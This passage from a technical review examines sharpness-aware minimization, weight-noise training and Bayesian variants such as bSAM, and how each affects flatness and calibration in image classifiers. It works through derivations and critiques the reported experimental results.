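Learned noise is a harder test, because training could shrink the noise and undo its effect on sharpness. Marusic and colleagues used Wenger and colleagues' method without a prior penalty to train a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with small batches and momentum. Peak sharpness with one sample was lower than in ordinary training at every learning rate they tried, and it rose towards 2/η as they increased the number of samples, M, from 1 to 16. Networks trained with fewer samples were also more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

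The reduction was smaller than the factor of two that γ = 1 implies. Marusic and colleagues attribute this to the noise being confined to the input and output layers, which leaves most of the gradient nearly noise-free and makes γ high. With γ = 5, the limit at η = 0.1 would be 16.7 with one sample. Their explanation is plausible, and their use of a variance-reduced gradient estimate would have a similar effect. But they fitted γ to the sharpness measurements rather than predicting it, so the agreement confirms the shape of the curve in M but not its level.

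It is also unclear how much the lower sharpness explains the better accuracy. Sharpness was measured at its peak, but with cross-entropy it later falls towards zero as the weights grow, so the gap may not persist in the finished network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared batch sizes and found that a flatter network can have a higher test error.

The advice to use few samples also conflicts with an earlier result. When Shen and colleagues drew more weight samples per training step with IVON, accuracy and NLL improved on CIFAR-10. This may be because IVON also uses the samples to estimate curvature, so extra samples improve its noise levels and step sizes as well as smoothing the gradient. Another possible reason is that IVON adds noise to every layer, which may make a single sample too noisy. An experiment that varied M and the number of noisy layers separately could distinguish these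 explanations.

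## How worst-case loss and expected loss are related

At a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of a small length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Independent noise with variance σ² on every weight raises the loss by ½σ² × trace(H) on average.

With d weights, such noise has a root-mean-square length of σ√d. If that length equals ρ, the average rise in loss is ½ρ² × trace(H)/d, which depends on the average eigenvalue of H rather than the largest. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. At length 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.5, and random noise raises it by about 0.00055 on average. The rise grows with the square of the length, so the noise would have to be about 30 times longer to match the worst case. In general, it would have to be √(d × λ_max/trace(H)) times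 longer.

The two losses can also rank minima in opposite orders. If all 1,000 eigenvalues were 0.2, the worst-case rise would drop to 0.001, but the trace would increase from about 110 to 200, so the expected loss would be higher.

### Random noise against SAM

Experiments on real networks show a similar gap. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) perturbed an 18-layer ResNet after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Random noise needed a radius roughly 100 times that of SAM's perturbation to raise the training loss by a similar amount. For a network of 11 million weights, the formula above would then make the trace about 1,100 times the largest eigenvalue. This is a rough estimate, because the noise was not equal across weights and SAM's step is not the exact worst case.

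They scaled the noise in proportion to each filter's length. At their usual setting, each weight's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 times that length, so a filter with 4,608 weights, the size in the network's last layers, gets noise about 0.68 times as long as the filter itself. SAM's perturbation is much smaller relative to the weights, with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 in a network whose full weight vector is about 80 long at the start of training.

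Noise this large makes it hard for training to converge. Their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term that never shrinks, 2β²σ²d, where β is an upper bound on the curvature. Si and Yun found a similar term for SAM, proportional to ρ². But σ²d is the squared length of the noise, so a radius 100 times larger makes the term at least 10,000 times larger.

The proposed remedy is to average two gradients at each step, one at the noisy weights and one at the unperturbed weights. With equal shares, the term falls to a quarter. A further refinement, adaptive noise, gives less noise to filters that have recently had large gradients. The table shows test accuracy:

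| Network and data | Ordinary | SAM | Noise | Adaptive noise | Mixed gradients | Mixed and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.10% | 80.48% | 80.21% | 80.71% | 81.18% | 81.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 82.51% | 84.68% | 83.67% | 83.96% | 84.37% | 84.62% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.62% | 77.15% | 76.77% | 77.02% | 77.82% | 78.04% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 68.12% | 68.98% | 68.40% | 68.74% | 69.42% | 69.76% |
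| Computation | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| Training time | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Plain noise takes half of SAM's computation and achieves most of SAM's gain for ResNet-18, about half for the WideResNet and less than a third for ResNet-50. Mixing the gradients does better than SAM on ImageNet, but the comparison is less favourable than the last row suggests. The two gradients don't depend on each other, so two processors can compute them at once, whereas SAM has to finish one before starting the other. Without the extra hardware, training doesn't take half as long as with SAM. Each mixed update also uses two different batches, so the network sees twice as many images per update. That could help on ImageNet because, as the researchers note, networks are usually under-trained there after 90 epochs.

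In an earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2022) equalised the computation by training on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with SAM or mixed gradients and 200 epochs with ordinary training. ResNet-18 reached 79.95% accuracy with mixed gradients, 79.42% with SAM and 78.10% with ordinary training, and mixed gradients also gave the highest accuracy for the other three networks. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18's accuracy was 61.21% with mixed gradients, 58.22% with SAM and 56.42% with ordinary training. For a WideResNet-28-10, mixed gradients were only 0.3 points more accurate than SAM.

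The 2022 paper gives three ImageNet accuracies for mixed gradients with ordinary noise, and the 2024 paper gives the same three for mixed gradients with adaptive noise. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, and it is unclear which method produced these accuracies.

SAM's perturbation has to target the same examples as the update, so SAM doesn't seem to be just a more efficient way of getting what noise provides. When the 2024 experiments used one batch to compute SAM's perturbation and another to compute the update, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost the level of ordinary training. Mixed and adaptive training lost no accuracy when the batches differed. The drop for SAM fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that sharing a perturbation among too many examples removes the benefit.

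Networks trained with plain noise also had a flatter loss along random directions than networks trained with SAM, but a much larger top Hessian eigenvalue. The researchers suggest that training with so much noise converged poorly. But the training objective would also explain this result, since noise mainly penalises the Hessian's trace, which is proportional to the average curvature, rather than its largest eigenvalue.

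### Losses between the mean and the maximum

A single formula connects the two losses. Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, train on

L_t(θ) = (1/t) log E[exp(t L(θ + ε))],

where ε is random noise within a ball of radius ρ and t ≥ 0 is the tilt. As t approaches 0, L_t becomes the expected loss. As t grows, it approaches the worst-case loss, provided the noise can reach every part of the ball. For small t it is roughly the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance of the loss. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) defines a still broader class that includes this one.

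Suppose two perturbations are equally likely and lead to losses of 0 and 1. The expected loss is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is 1. L_t is 0.62 at t = 1 and 0.93 at t = 10.

The noise has to be bounded for the formula to work at large t. With Gaussian noise at a quadratic minimum,

L_t = L(θ) − (1/2t) Σ log(1 − tσ²λ_i),

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues λ_i. For small t the added term is ½σ² × trace(H). As t rises, the largest eigenvalue contributes a growing share, and at t = 1/(σ²λ_max) the whole expression becomes infinite. Within a ball it can never exceed the worst-case loss.

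The tilted loss is also the value of a game. By a standard identity, often named after Donsker and Varadhan,

L_t(θ) = max over ν of { E_ν[L(θ + ε)] − (1/t) KL(ν ‖ μ) },

where μ is the original noise distribution and ν is any distribution that an adversary may use instead. The adversary wants a high loss but pays for moving away from μ. Its best choice, ν_t, multiplies the probability of each ε by exp(tL(θ + ε)) and rescales the result to add up to one. To check this, substitute ν_t into the definition of the divergence. For every ν, the quantity in braces then equals L_t(θ) − (1/t) KL(ν ‖ ν_t), which is highest when ν = ν_t.

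In the two-outcome example with t = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to 73%. Its average loss is 0.73, and subtracting the penalty of 0.11 for changing the noise leaves 0.62. When t is near zero, the penalty is so large that the adversary leaves the noise almost as it was. When t is very large, the penalty is negligible, and the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the worst perturbations. The coin-tossing adversary described earlier also chose a distribution, but could choose any within its range without a penalty.

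In large networks, the tilt has little effect unless t is very large. For uniform noise in a ball around a quadratic minimum, the steepest direction starts to dominate only when t reaches about d/(ρ²λ_max). This threshold is 1,000 in the example with 1,000 weights. For an 18-layer ResNet with 11 million weights, it is about 800,000, even with the largest radius that Li, Zhou and Bilmes tried (0.2) and the largest eigenvalue they measured (342). They tried values of t up to 100, at which the exact tilted loss near a minimum would be almost the same as the expected loss.

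Their algorithm, however, starts from three to five random points near θ and takes one gradient step of length ρ uphill from each, because drawing ε at random would mostly produce harmless perturbations. It then averages the gradients at the end points, giving more weight to points with higher loss. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a consistent estimate of the tilted loss. In effect, the algorithm averages several randomised SAM gradients, and the perturbations point uphill even when t = 0.

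On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet reached 71.39% accuracy with ordinary training, 76.52% with SAM and 77.78% with the tilted method. SAM reached 77.40% when it trained for as long as the tilted method did. A WideResNet reached 73.22% with ordinary training, 78.44% with SAM, 80.22% with the longer SAM training and 80.85% with the tilted method. Extra training time accounts for most of the tilted method's advantage over standard SAM. The tilted method also found clearly flatter solutions, with the ResNet's largest Hessian eigenvalue falling from 342 with ordinary training to 233 with SAM and 141 with the tilted method. Given the size of the threshold, the sampling procedure is a more likely cause than the tilted objective itself.

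### When the learner chooses the distribution

Variational training also involves a distribution and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but there the learner chooses the distribution, and chooses it to lower the loss. Divided by the number of examples N, the objective is E_q[L(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)/N. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is

−(1/N) log E_p[exp(−N L(θ))].

This is the tilted formula with t = −N and the prior p in place of the noise, and the best q is the exact Bayesian posterior. Bayesian learning therefore gives a value below the expected loss, while the tilted adversary gives one above it. In the two-outcome example, t = −1 gives a value of 0.38 and lowers the probability of the bad outcome to 27%. If the noise around the weights is fixed in advance, the learner can choose only where the noise is centred, and the objective contains the ordinary expected loss.

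Bayesian learning has an adversarial interpretation too, but with a different adversary. Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, treat the posterior as the solution of a minimisation problem and derive its dual, an equivalent problem in which an adversary changes the loss function at a cost that the prior determines. For the usual divergence, the game follows from the identity

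KL(q ‖ p) = max over h of { E_q[h(θ)] − log E_p[exp(h(θ))] },

where h is any function of the weights for which the two averages are finite. Substituting this into the variational objective gives

min over q of max over h of { E_q[N L(θ) + h(θ)] − log E_p[exp(h(θ))] }.

The adversary adds h to the total loss and is penalised by the last term. Its best h is log(q/p), up to a constant, so it adds most to the learner's loss at weights where q is largest relative to the prior p.

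Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayes-like procedures are adversarially robust. This is correct in the sense of this game, but the protection depends on the adversary's penalty. If new data raised the total loss by c for every setting of the weights, the adversary's penalty and the resulting upper bound on the learner's loss would both rise by exactly c. The duality therefore doesn't show that a Bayesian network is robust to attacks on inputs, SAM's perturbations or any particular distribution shift.

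### SAM as a relaxation of Bayes

*SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022) connects SAM to the variational objective. The variational learner maximises E_q[−ℓ(θ)] − KL(q ‖ p), where ℓ(θ) = N L(θ) is the total loss. The proof replaces the first term with a more pessimistic one.

For a single weight and a Gaussian q with mean ω and variance v, the proof describes q by the averages of θ and θ², u = (ω, ω² + v). Let f(u) be the expected negative loss, E_q[−ℓ(θ)]. The Fenchel conjugate of f is

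f*(κ) = max over u of { ⟨κ, u⟩ − f(u) },

where ⟨κ, u⟩ is the inner product. Applying the same operation to f* gives the biconjugate f**. Geometrically, f* determines how high a plane with slope κ can be placed without rising above f, and f** is the upper edge of all such planes. It is the highest convex function that never exceeds f. Since f is minus the expected loss, −f** is never lower than the expected loss. This is the "optimal relaxation" of the title.

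The worst case enters through f*. Both terms inside its maximum are averages over q, so f*(κ) is the largest average of κ₁θ + κ₂θ² + ℓ(θ) that any Gaussian can achieve. An average can't exceed the highest value, but a Gaussian can come arbitrarily close to it by shrinking onto the best point. The maximum over distributions therefore becomes a maximum over single weight settings. The slope κ corresponds to a second Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², and rewriting f* in those terms produces

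max over ε of { ℓ(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²) },

plus a term without ε. The derivation depends on letting the Gaussian shrink. Möllenhoff and Khan note that it fails if the covariance is fixed from the start, so the theorem does not directly cover training with noise of a fixed size, as in the random-perturbation experiments.

Putting f** into the variational objective and solving for u leaves a minimisation over m and σ:

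R(m, σ) = max over ε of { ℓ(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²) } + ½δ′‖m‖² − ½d log(σ²δ′).

Here 1/δ′ equals σ² plus the prior's variance. With σ fixed, the last term is constant, and R looks like SAM with weight decay:

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ + ε) + ½δ‖θ‖².

The difference is that SAM limits the length of ε, while R charges for it. To match them, the proof compares stationary points, where the derivatives with respect to both the weights and ε satisfy the usual conditions. In R, ε equals σ² times the gradient at the perturbed weights. In SAM, if ‖ε‖ = ρ, it equals ρ times that gradient divided by the gradient's length. The conditions agree when δ′ = δ and

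σ² = ρ/‖∇ℓ(θ + ε)‖.

The assumption ‖ε‖ = ρ excludes cases in which the loss peaks inside the ball, where the gradient would be zero. Möllenhoff and Khan consider such a peak unlikely near the flat minima that training finds.

The loss ℓ(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)) with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.179 illustrates the match. SAM's worst perturbation lowers w by 0.5, and its solution is w = 1.5. At the perturbed weight, w = 1, the slope has magnitude 0.269, so the matching variance is σ² = 0.5/0.269 = 1.86. With that variance, R also has its stationary point at w = 1.5, where its worst perturbation is also −0.5. If ρ doubles to 1, the solution moves to about 1.77 and the matching σ² rises to 3.16, which is less than double. The conversion between ρ and σ therefore depends on where training ends, although the paper describes them as playing exactly the same role.

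As worded, the theorem equates the minimisers of the two objectives, but its proof matches only stationary points of this kind. At such points the gradient at the perturbed weights is −δθ, so the worst perturbation must point from θ straight towards zero, as it does in the logistic example. But at the minimum of the quadratic loss ½hw², both +ρ and −ρ are worst-case perturbations, and neither satisfies the conditions. Both objectives still have their minimum at w = 0 if σ² is below 1/h, so the theorem's conclusion holds in this case, although the proof doesn't establish it.

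SAM returns a single set of weights rather than a posterior, and it predicts without averaging. These weights correspond to the mean m for one fixed σ. The matching formula assigns a variance to the solution, but SAM does not fit that variance to represent uncertainty. The theorem also assumes the exact worst perturbation, whereas SAM approximates it with one gradient step on a batch. The theorem gives a reason to expect that minimizing worst-case or expected loss will similarly favor flat regions, but not that SAM's confidence will be calibrated.

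### bSAM

To obtain a posterior, Möllenhoff and Khan learn the variances as well. Their method, Bayesian SAM (bSAM), keeps a mean ω and a positive number s for every weight, and treats 1/(Ns) as that weight's variance. One step, with all operations applied to each weight separately, is:

1. Draw θ from the current Gaussian and compute the gradient g of a batch's loss there.
2. Set ε = ρg/s.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at ω + ε.
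4. Add the weight-decay term δω to g′ and average the result over recent steps to get ḡ.
5. Move s a little towards √s × |g| + δ + γ, where γ is a small constant.
6. Replace ω with ω − αḡ/s, where α is the learning rate.

Weights with a large s get less noise, smaller perturbations and smaller updates. Like SAM, the method needs two gradients per step, and the extra random draw adds almost no computation. The perturbation no longer has length ρ, because it approximates the solution to the version of the problem that penalizes length.

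On a small two-dimensional classification problem, bSAM's probabilities were close to those of the exact posterior, while SAM's were overconfident. On image data, Möllenhoff and Khan averaged bSAM's predictions over 32 weight samples. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, computed with 20 bins:

| Network and data | SGD | SAM | bSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.76%, 0.0304 | 95.72%, 0.0134 | 96.15%, 0.0049 |
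| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.54%, 0.0501 | 78.74%, 0.0445 | 80.22%, 0.0311 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 66.48%, 0.0524 | 67.27%, 0.0481 | 68.22%, 0.0258 |
| ResNet-20, TinyImageNet | 52.01%, 0.0330 | 52.25%, 0.0155 | 52.90%, 0.0199 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 55.82%, 0.1695 | 58.58%, 0.0989 | 62.64%, 0.0311 |

bSAM was the most accurate in every row and had the lowest ECE in all but one. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the NLL also improved, from 0.98 with SGD to 0.79 with SAM and 0.70 with bSAM. The gains were largest without data augmentation.

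As with IVON, at least part of the calibration gain comes from posterior averaging. SGD and SAM predicted with one set of weights, while bSAM averaged predictions over 32, and Möllenhoff and Khan found that averaging over more samples consistently improved bSAM's results. The base optimiser also has a large effect. With data augmentation, SAM combined with Adam gave the ResNet-20 an ECE of 0.0166 on CIFAR-100, lower than bSAM's, although its accuracy was nearly three points worse. All these results are for clean images.

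### Posteriors that prefer flat regions

Another way to combine the two approaches is to let the learner choose a distribution and then let an adversary perturb every network in it. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the loss in the variational objective with the worst-case loss:

min over q of { N E_q[max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)] + KL(q ‖ p) }.

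The solution has the same form as the ordinary posterior: the prior multiplied by exp(−N × worst-case loss) and rescaled. Any positive multiplier can replace N. This objective keeps the average over q and adds a maximum around each sample, whereas Möllenhoff and Khan's relaxation replaces the average with a maximum.

For example, suppose a one-weight loss has two equally deep minima, far apart, with curvatures 9 and 1. Let N = 100 and ρ = 0.1, and let the prior be flat. The ordinary posterior puts 3 times as much probability around the flatter minimum as around the sharper one, because a wider range of weights there fits the data well. For the flat-seeking posterior, the ratio is about 350. Its standard deviation around the flatter minimum is also smaller, at 0.07 instead of 0.10. Samples that lie closer together tend to give more similar predictions, so averaging them would lower the network's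 confidence less. Seeking flat regions could therefore help or harm calibration.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the objective with a bound on the loss on new data. Like the theorem behind SAM, the bound adds a term that depends on the size of the weights, in this case the size of the largest weight vector allowed. The term vanishes as the training set grows, but it could be very large for a real network. The resulting distribution is also not a standard Bayesian posterior, because the worst perturbation depends on the full training set, so the likelihood of one example changes when others are added.

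For a Gaussian q, the algorithm draws the noise, finds a perturbation of the means that raises the loss, and updates the distribution with the gradient at the perturbed means. Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to five Bayesian methods, including dropout and ensembles, and reported better accuracy, NLL and ECE than the original versions. Since the original versions also average over several networks, this comparison is a fairer test of flatness than comparing bSAM with a single SAM network.

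An adversary can also replace the learner's whole distribution with a nearby one. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of distributional robustness is a probabilistic extension of SAM. In the flat-seeking objective, the adversary can move each sampled network by at most ρ. If only the root-mean-square distance has to stay within ρ, the adversary can leave three quarters of the probability in place and move the rest by 2ρ, which raises the expected loss more if the loss rises steeply just beyond ρ.

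Around a single network at a quadratic minimum, the two limits give the same worst-case increase in loss, ½ρ²λ_max. If a penalty of 1/(2σ²) per unit of mean squared distance replaces the limit, the adversary's best value is the maximum over ε of ℓ(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²), the same term as in Möllenhoff and Khan's relaxed objective.

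## Does weight perturbation make confidence match accuracy?

Several experiments have found a lower ECE with SAM than with ordinary training, even though SAM does not average its predictions over weight samples. Tan and colleagues propose that SAM lowers ECE by implicitly rewarding uncertainty in the network's predictions.

### The entropy argument

For one training example, let p be the probability that the network gives the correct label, so that the loss is ℓ = −log p, and let g be the gradient of this loss. SAM's uphill step of length ρ changes p to p̃. By Taylor's theorem, the loss after the step is exactly

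ℓ + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²κ,

where κ is the curvature along g at some point on the way. If κ is at least −‖g‖/ρ, the last term can cancel at most half of the second, so the loss rises by at least ½ρ‖g‖. In terms of probabilities,

p̃ ≤ exp(−ρ‖g‖/2) × p.

The next step brings in the binary entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = ½. Tan and colleagues prove that

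−log p̃ ≥ −log p − λH(p) + H(p̃), with λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p).

Since p̃ is below p, λ is above 1. They conclude that lowering the perturbed loss on the left emphasizes raising H(p) more than lowering H(p̃). A higher H(p) means p is further from 1, so training should discourage overconfidence. Focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, has a similar justification.

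The inequality is correct but very loose. Suppose p = 0.95 and ρ‖g‖ = 0.2, with p̃ at its upper bound. Then p̃ is about 0.86 and λ is 2.8. The perturbed loss is 0.151, while the right-hand side is 0.051 − 0.557 + 0.406, or about −0.10. The loss cannot be negative, so a lower bound of −0.10 gives no information.

The bound is loose in general, not only for these numbers. The exact increase in the loss is log(p/p̃), which is positive. The proof replaces it with minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never positive, and then loosens the result again. The right-hand side is therefore never higher than the ordinary loss. The entropy terms could change a lot without forcing the perturbed loss to change.

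In a simple model, the conditions hold and SAM still makes the network overconfident. Suppose every example has the same input, 80% of the labels are class 1, and a single weight w is the difference between the two logits. The loss is convex, so the curvature condition holds everywhere. Ordinary training settles at a confidence of 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated. If SAM perturbs w separately for each example with ρ = 1, it shifts w down by 1 for class 1 and up by 1 for class 2. Its updates then balance at w = 2.15, where the confidence is 0.90.

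This happens because SAM's gradient for each example is proportional to 1 − p̃ instead of 1 − p. It pushes λ times as hard towards the label, so in this model λ measures how much SAM strengthens the incentive to be confident. The model is much simpler than a deep network, which can memorise individual labels and push p towards 1 on all of them. SAM may reduce overconfidence in deep networks by interfering with this memorisation, but that does not follow from the inequality.

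The argument is even weaker for batches, because when several examples share a perturbation, the same proof applies only to the geometric mean of their probabilities. Two examples with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50 have a geometric mean of 0.70. A step that changed them to 0.995 and 0.40 would lower the mean to 0.63, but it would also make the network more confident about the example it was already more confident about.

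The curvature condition is probably the least serious problem. With ‖g‖ = 1, it allows the loss to have curvature down to −20 when ρ = 0.05, but only down to −5 when ρ = 0.2. Tan and colleagues state the condition for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is stricter than necessary because the proof uses only the curvature along the gradient. They checked it on batches during training, for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and found that it held with a constant radius. They also point out that shrinking ρ can always satisfy the condition, but exp(−ρ‖g‖/2) then approaches 1 and the first step of the argument gives almost no guarantee.

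### What the experiments found

Experiments support the claim that SAM lowers confidence better than the proof does. When Tan and colleagues raised ρ from 0.02 to 0.2 in two ResNets, prediction entropy kept rising on both CIFAR datasets. ECE on CIFAR-10 fell and then rose, probably because SAM kept lowering confidence after it matched accuracy. If so, an overconfident network becomes calibrated at some ρ and underconfident at larger values, so the benefit depends on tuning ρ and on how overconfident the network was initially.

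Their main comparison uses a wide ResNet and averages three runs. ECE uses 15 bins, and "scaled" means after temperature scaling:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Scaled ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Scaled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.83% | 2.36% | 1.06% | 81.01% | 3.95% | 3.38% |
| Variational training | 94.33% | 3.14% | 0.76% | 76.30% | 10.29% | 2.08% |
| Focal loss | 95.91% | 1.16% | 1.01% | 80.55% | 2.84% | 2.75% |
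| bSAM | 96.45% | 1.82% | 0.70% | 80.59% | 8.27% | 2.59% |
| SAM | 96.91% | 0.86% | 0.52% | 82.93% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| CSAM | 96.97% | 0.50% | 0.47% | 83.07% | 1.93% | 1.54% |

SAM reduces ECE by almost two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by nearly half on CIFAR-100, and it also improves accuracy. Two other methods had about the same ECE as SAM on CIFAR-10 before scaling, but both were less accurate. MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, had an ECE of 0.88%, and AdaFocal, an adaptive form of focal loss, had 0.91%.

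The reduction was larger for networks that started out more overconfident. For the 56-layer ResNet, ECE fell from 3.89% to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.29% to 1.66% on CIFAR-100. For an 18-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet, it fell from 7.65% to 3.46%. Möllenhoff and Khan found only a small reduction with SAM for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. ECE seems to fall reliably, but by amounts that vary between experiments.

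Small differences in the wide-ResNet comparison deserve some caution because the paper reports some details inconsistently. The network is listed as WideResNet-20-10 in the main text and WRN-28-10 in the appendix. More importantly, two tables differ on CIFAR-10 ECE. DualFocal, another variant of focal loss, has an ECE of 1.74% in one and 4.74% in the other, and mixup, which trains on blends of images, has 2.21% and 4.66%. The CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary training, SAM and CSAM match.

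### CSAM

CSAM (calibrated SAM) is Tan and colleagues' own variant. It takes SAM's usual uphill step, then changes the loss whose gradient updates the weights:

- −log p̃ if p̃ ≤ ½;
- −(1 + p̃)^(−γ) log p̃ if p̃ > ½.

The parameter γ, which ranges from 0 to 2, sets the strength of the change, and γ = 0 gives ordinary SAM. With γ = 1, an example with p̃ = 0.86 has its loss multiplied by 1/1.86, or 0.54. The multiplier drops abruptly from 1 to 0.67 as p̃ passes ½, then declines only to 0.50 as p̃ approaches 1. CSAM therefore mostly divides the examples into two groups and reduces the loss of the confident group. It still rewards higher confidence on those examples, but less than SAM does.

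The formal justification for CSAM is a version of the same entropy inequality. When p̃ is above ½, the coefficient of H(p̃) falls from 1 to 1 − γ/2, while the coefficient of H(p) stays at λ. The bound therefore favours raising H(p) more strongly, but it is as uninformative as before, so CSAM has to be judged on its experimental results.

Those results depend on ρ and γ together. The following ECEs are for a 56-layer ResNet:

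| Data and radius | γ = 0 (SAM) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.05 | 1.77% | 1.46% | 1.09% | 0.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.1 | 0.82% | 0.54% | 0.69% | 1.34% | 2.04% |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 0.05 | 8.83% | 7.52% | 6.24% | 4.86% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 0.1 | 6.17% | 4.34% | 3.26% | 1.84% | 1.42% |

Doubling SAM's radius on CIFAR-10 cuts its ECE by more than half with almost no change in accuracy, so SAM with a better radius can achieve much of what CSAM does at ρ = 0.05. On CIFAR-100, SAM reached an ECE of 1.66% with ρ = 0.2. CSAM's best settings are still somewhat better, but it has one more number to tune, and setting γ too high at ρ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 makes it worse calibrated than SAM. Tan and colleagues also report a separate CIFAR-10 sweep at ρ = 0.05 in which γ = 1 was best and γ = 2 was much worse, which contradicts the first row of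 the table.

### Why bSAM does worse here than in its own paper

Möllenhoff and Khan found bSAM better calibrated than SAM on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, with an ECE of 0.57% against 2.66%. In the wide-ResNet comparison, SAM was better calibrated on both datasets, and bSAM's ECE on CIFAR-100 was about four times SAM's.

Tan and colleagues suggest that bSAM's extra settings make it harder to tune. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay with ordinary training and reused those values for SAM, while for the competing methods they generally followed recommended settings. Settings that suit a small ResNet may not suit a very wide one, and bSAM's initial noise and the rate at which it adapts could both need changing.

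The architecture may also matter because of how it normalises activations. The 20-layer ResNet in bSAM's paper used filter response normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in a batch. Wide ResNets normally use batch normalisation, and Shen and colleagues found that IVON, a related variational method, works poorly with it.

In the table, rescaling with a single temperature lowers bSAM's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 8.27% to 2.59%, and lowers variational training's even more, from 10.29% to 2.08%. Most of the calibration error in both was therefore a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. Badly chosen noise would produce that pattern, and so would averaging over too few weight samples.

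In both papers, the researchers' own method beats the rival method they reproduced. Both comparisons were run by researchers with a stake in one of the methods, so they don't establish whether SAM or bSAM is better calibrated when both are well tuned. Both papers also report that SAM is better calibrated than ordinary training.

### What remains after temperature scaling

If SAM mainly lowers confidence across the board, temperature scaling should have much the same effect with almost no extra computation, whereas SAM roughly doubles the computation for training. Temperature scaling requires some held-out data, but so does choosing SAM's perturbation radius ρ. A fair test therefore compares models trained with and without SAM after fitting a temperature to each.

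Tan and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet. They used 20% of its validation images to choose when to stop training and to fit the temperatures, and measured ECE on the rest. The vision transformers are small ones that divide each image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. Each cell gives ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Network | Ordinary training | SAM | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.39%, 1.80% | 1.52%, 1.54% | 1.18%, 1.09% |
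| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 9.11%, 2.63% | 3.04%, 1.18% | 2.88%, 0.92% |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 9.72%, 3.66% | 1.76%, 1.66% | 1.58%, 1.34% |

For ResNet-50, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, shrinks SAM's advantage over ordinary training by 86%, from 1.87 percentage points to 0.26. For the vision transformers, it removes about three quarters of the advantage, leaving 1.45 and 2.00 points. These remaining advantages are large enough to matter, and they show that SAM does something that a uniform change of confidence cannot, at least in these networks.

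Part of the transformers' gain may come from better training in general. SAM raised their accuracy by about four points, compared with 0.35 points for ResNet-50, which suggests that they overfitted badly under ordinary training. Minderer and colleagues had found vision transformers to be well calibrated. Tan and colleagues think their own results may differ because they trained their networks from scratch, while Minderer's were pretrained. The large gains might therefore not carry over to pretrained transformers.

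Tan and colleagues also claim that SAM without temperature scaling is generally better calibrated than ordinary training with temperature scaling. This holds for the wide ResNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer with 16-pixel patches. It fails for the transformer with 32-pixel patches, where calibration error is 3.04% for unscaled SAM and 2.63% for scaled ordinary training, and in a separate comparison of SAM variants on CIFAR-10, where it is 1.83% for unscaled SAM and 1.03% for scaled ordinary training. Temperature scaling is worth using with either method whenever a temperature can be fitted.

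Scaling also changes the order of the other methods. In the comparison of variants on CIFAR-100, ASAM, which adjusts the perturbation to the size of each weight, had an ECE of 6.48%, much worse than SAM's 1.59%. After scaling, they were practically equal, at 1.31% and 1.38%. In the wide-ResNet comparison on CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble, which trains several networks that share most of their weights, had the lowest ECE after scaling, at 0.41%, slightly better than CSAM's 0.47%. A raw ECE often reflects a method's typical level of confidence more than how well that confidence distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

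The ImageNet figures don't include the spread between runs, but a second set of results for the transformer with 32-pixel patches shows how much they can vary. In that set, ordinary training had an ECE of 11.56%, SAM 2.47% and CSAM 1.79%, each from a single run. Margin-based label smoothing, which discourages large gaps between logits, had a lower ECE than SAM, at 2.21%, though its accuracy was more than two points worse. SAM's advantage over ordinary training is far larger than these variations, but the 0.26-point advantage that remains for ResNet-50 after scaling is not.

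### Does curvature drive calibration?

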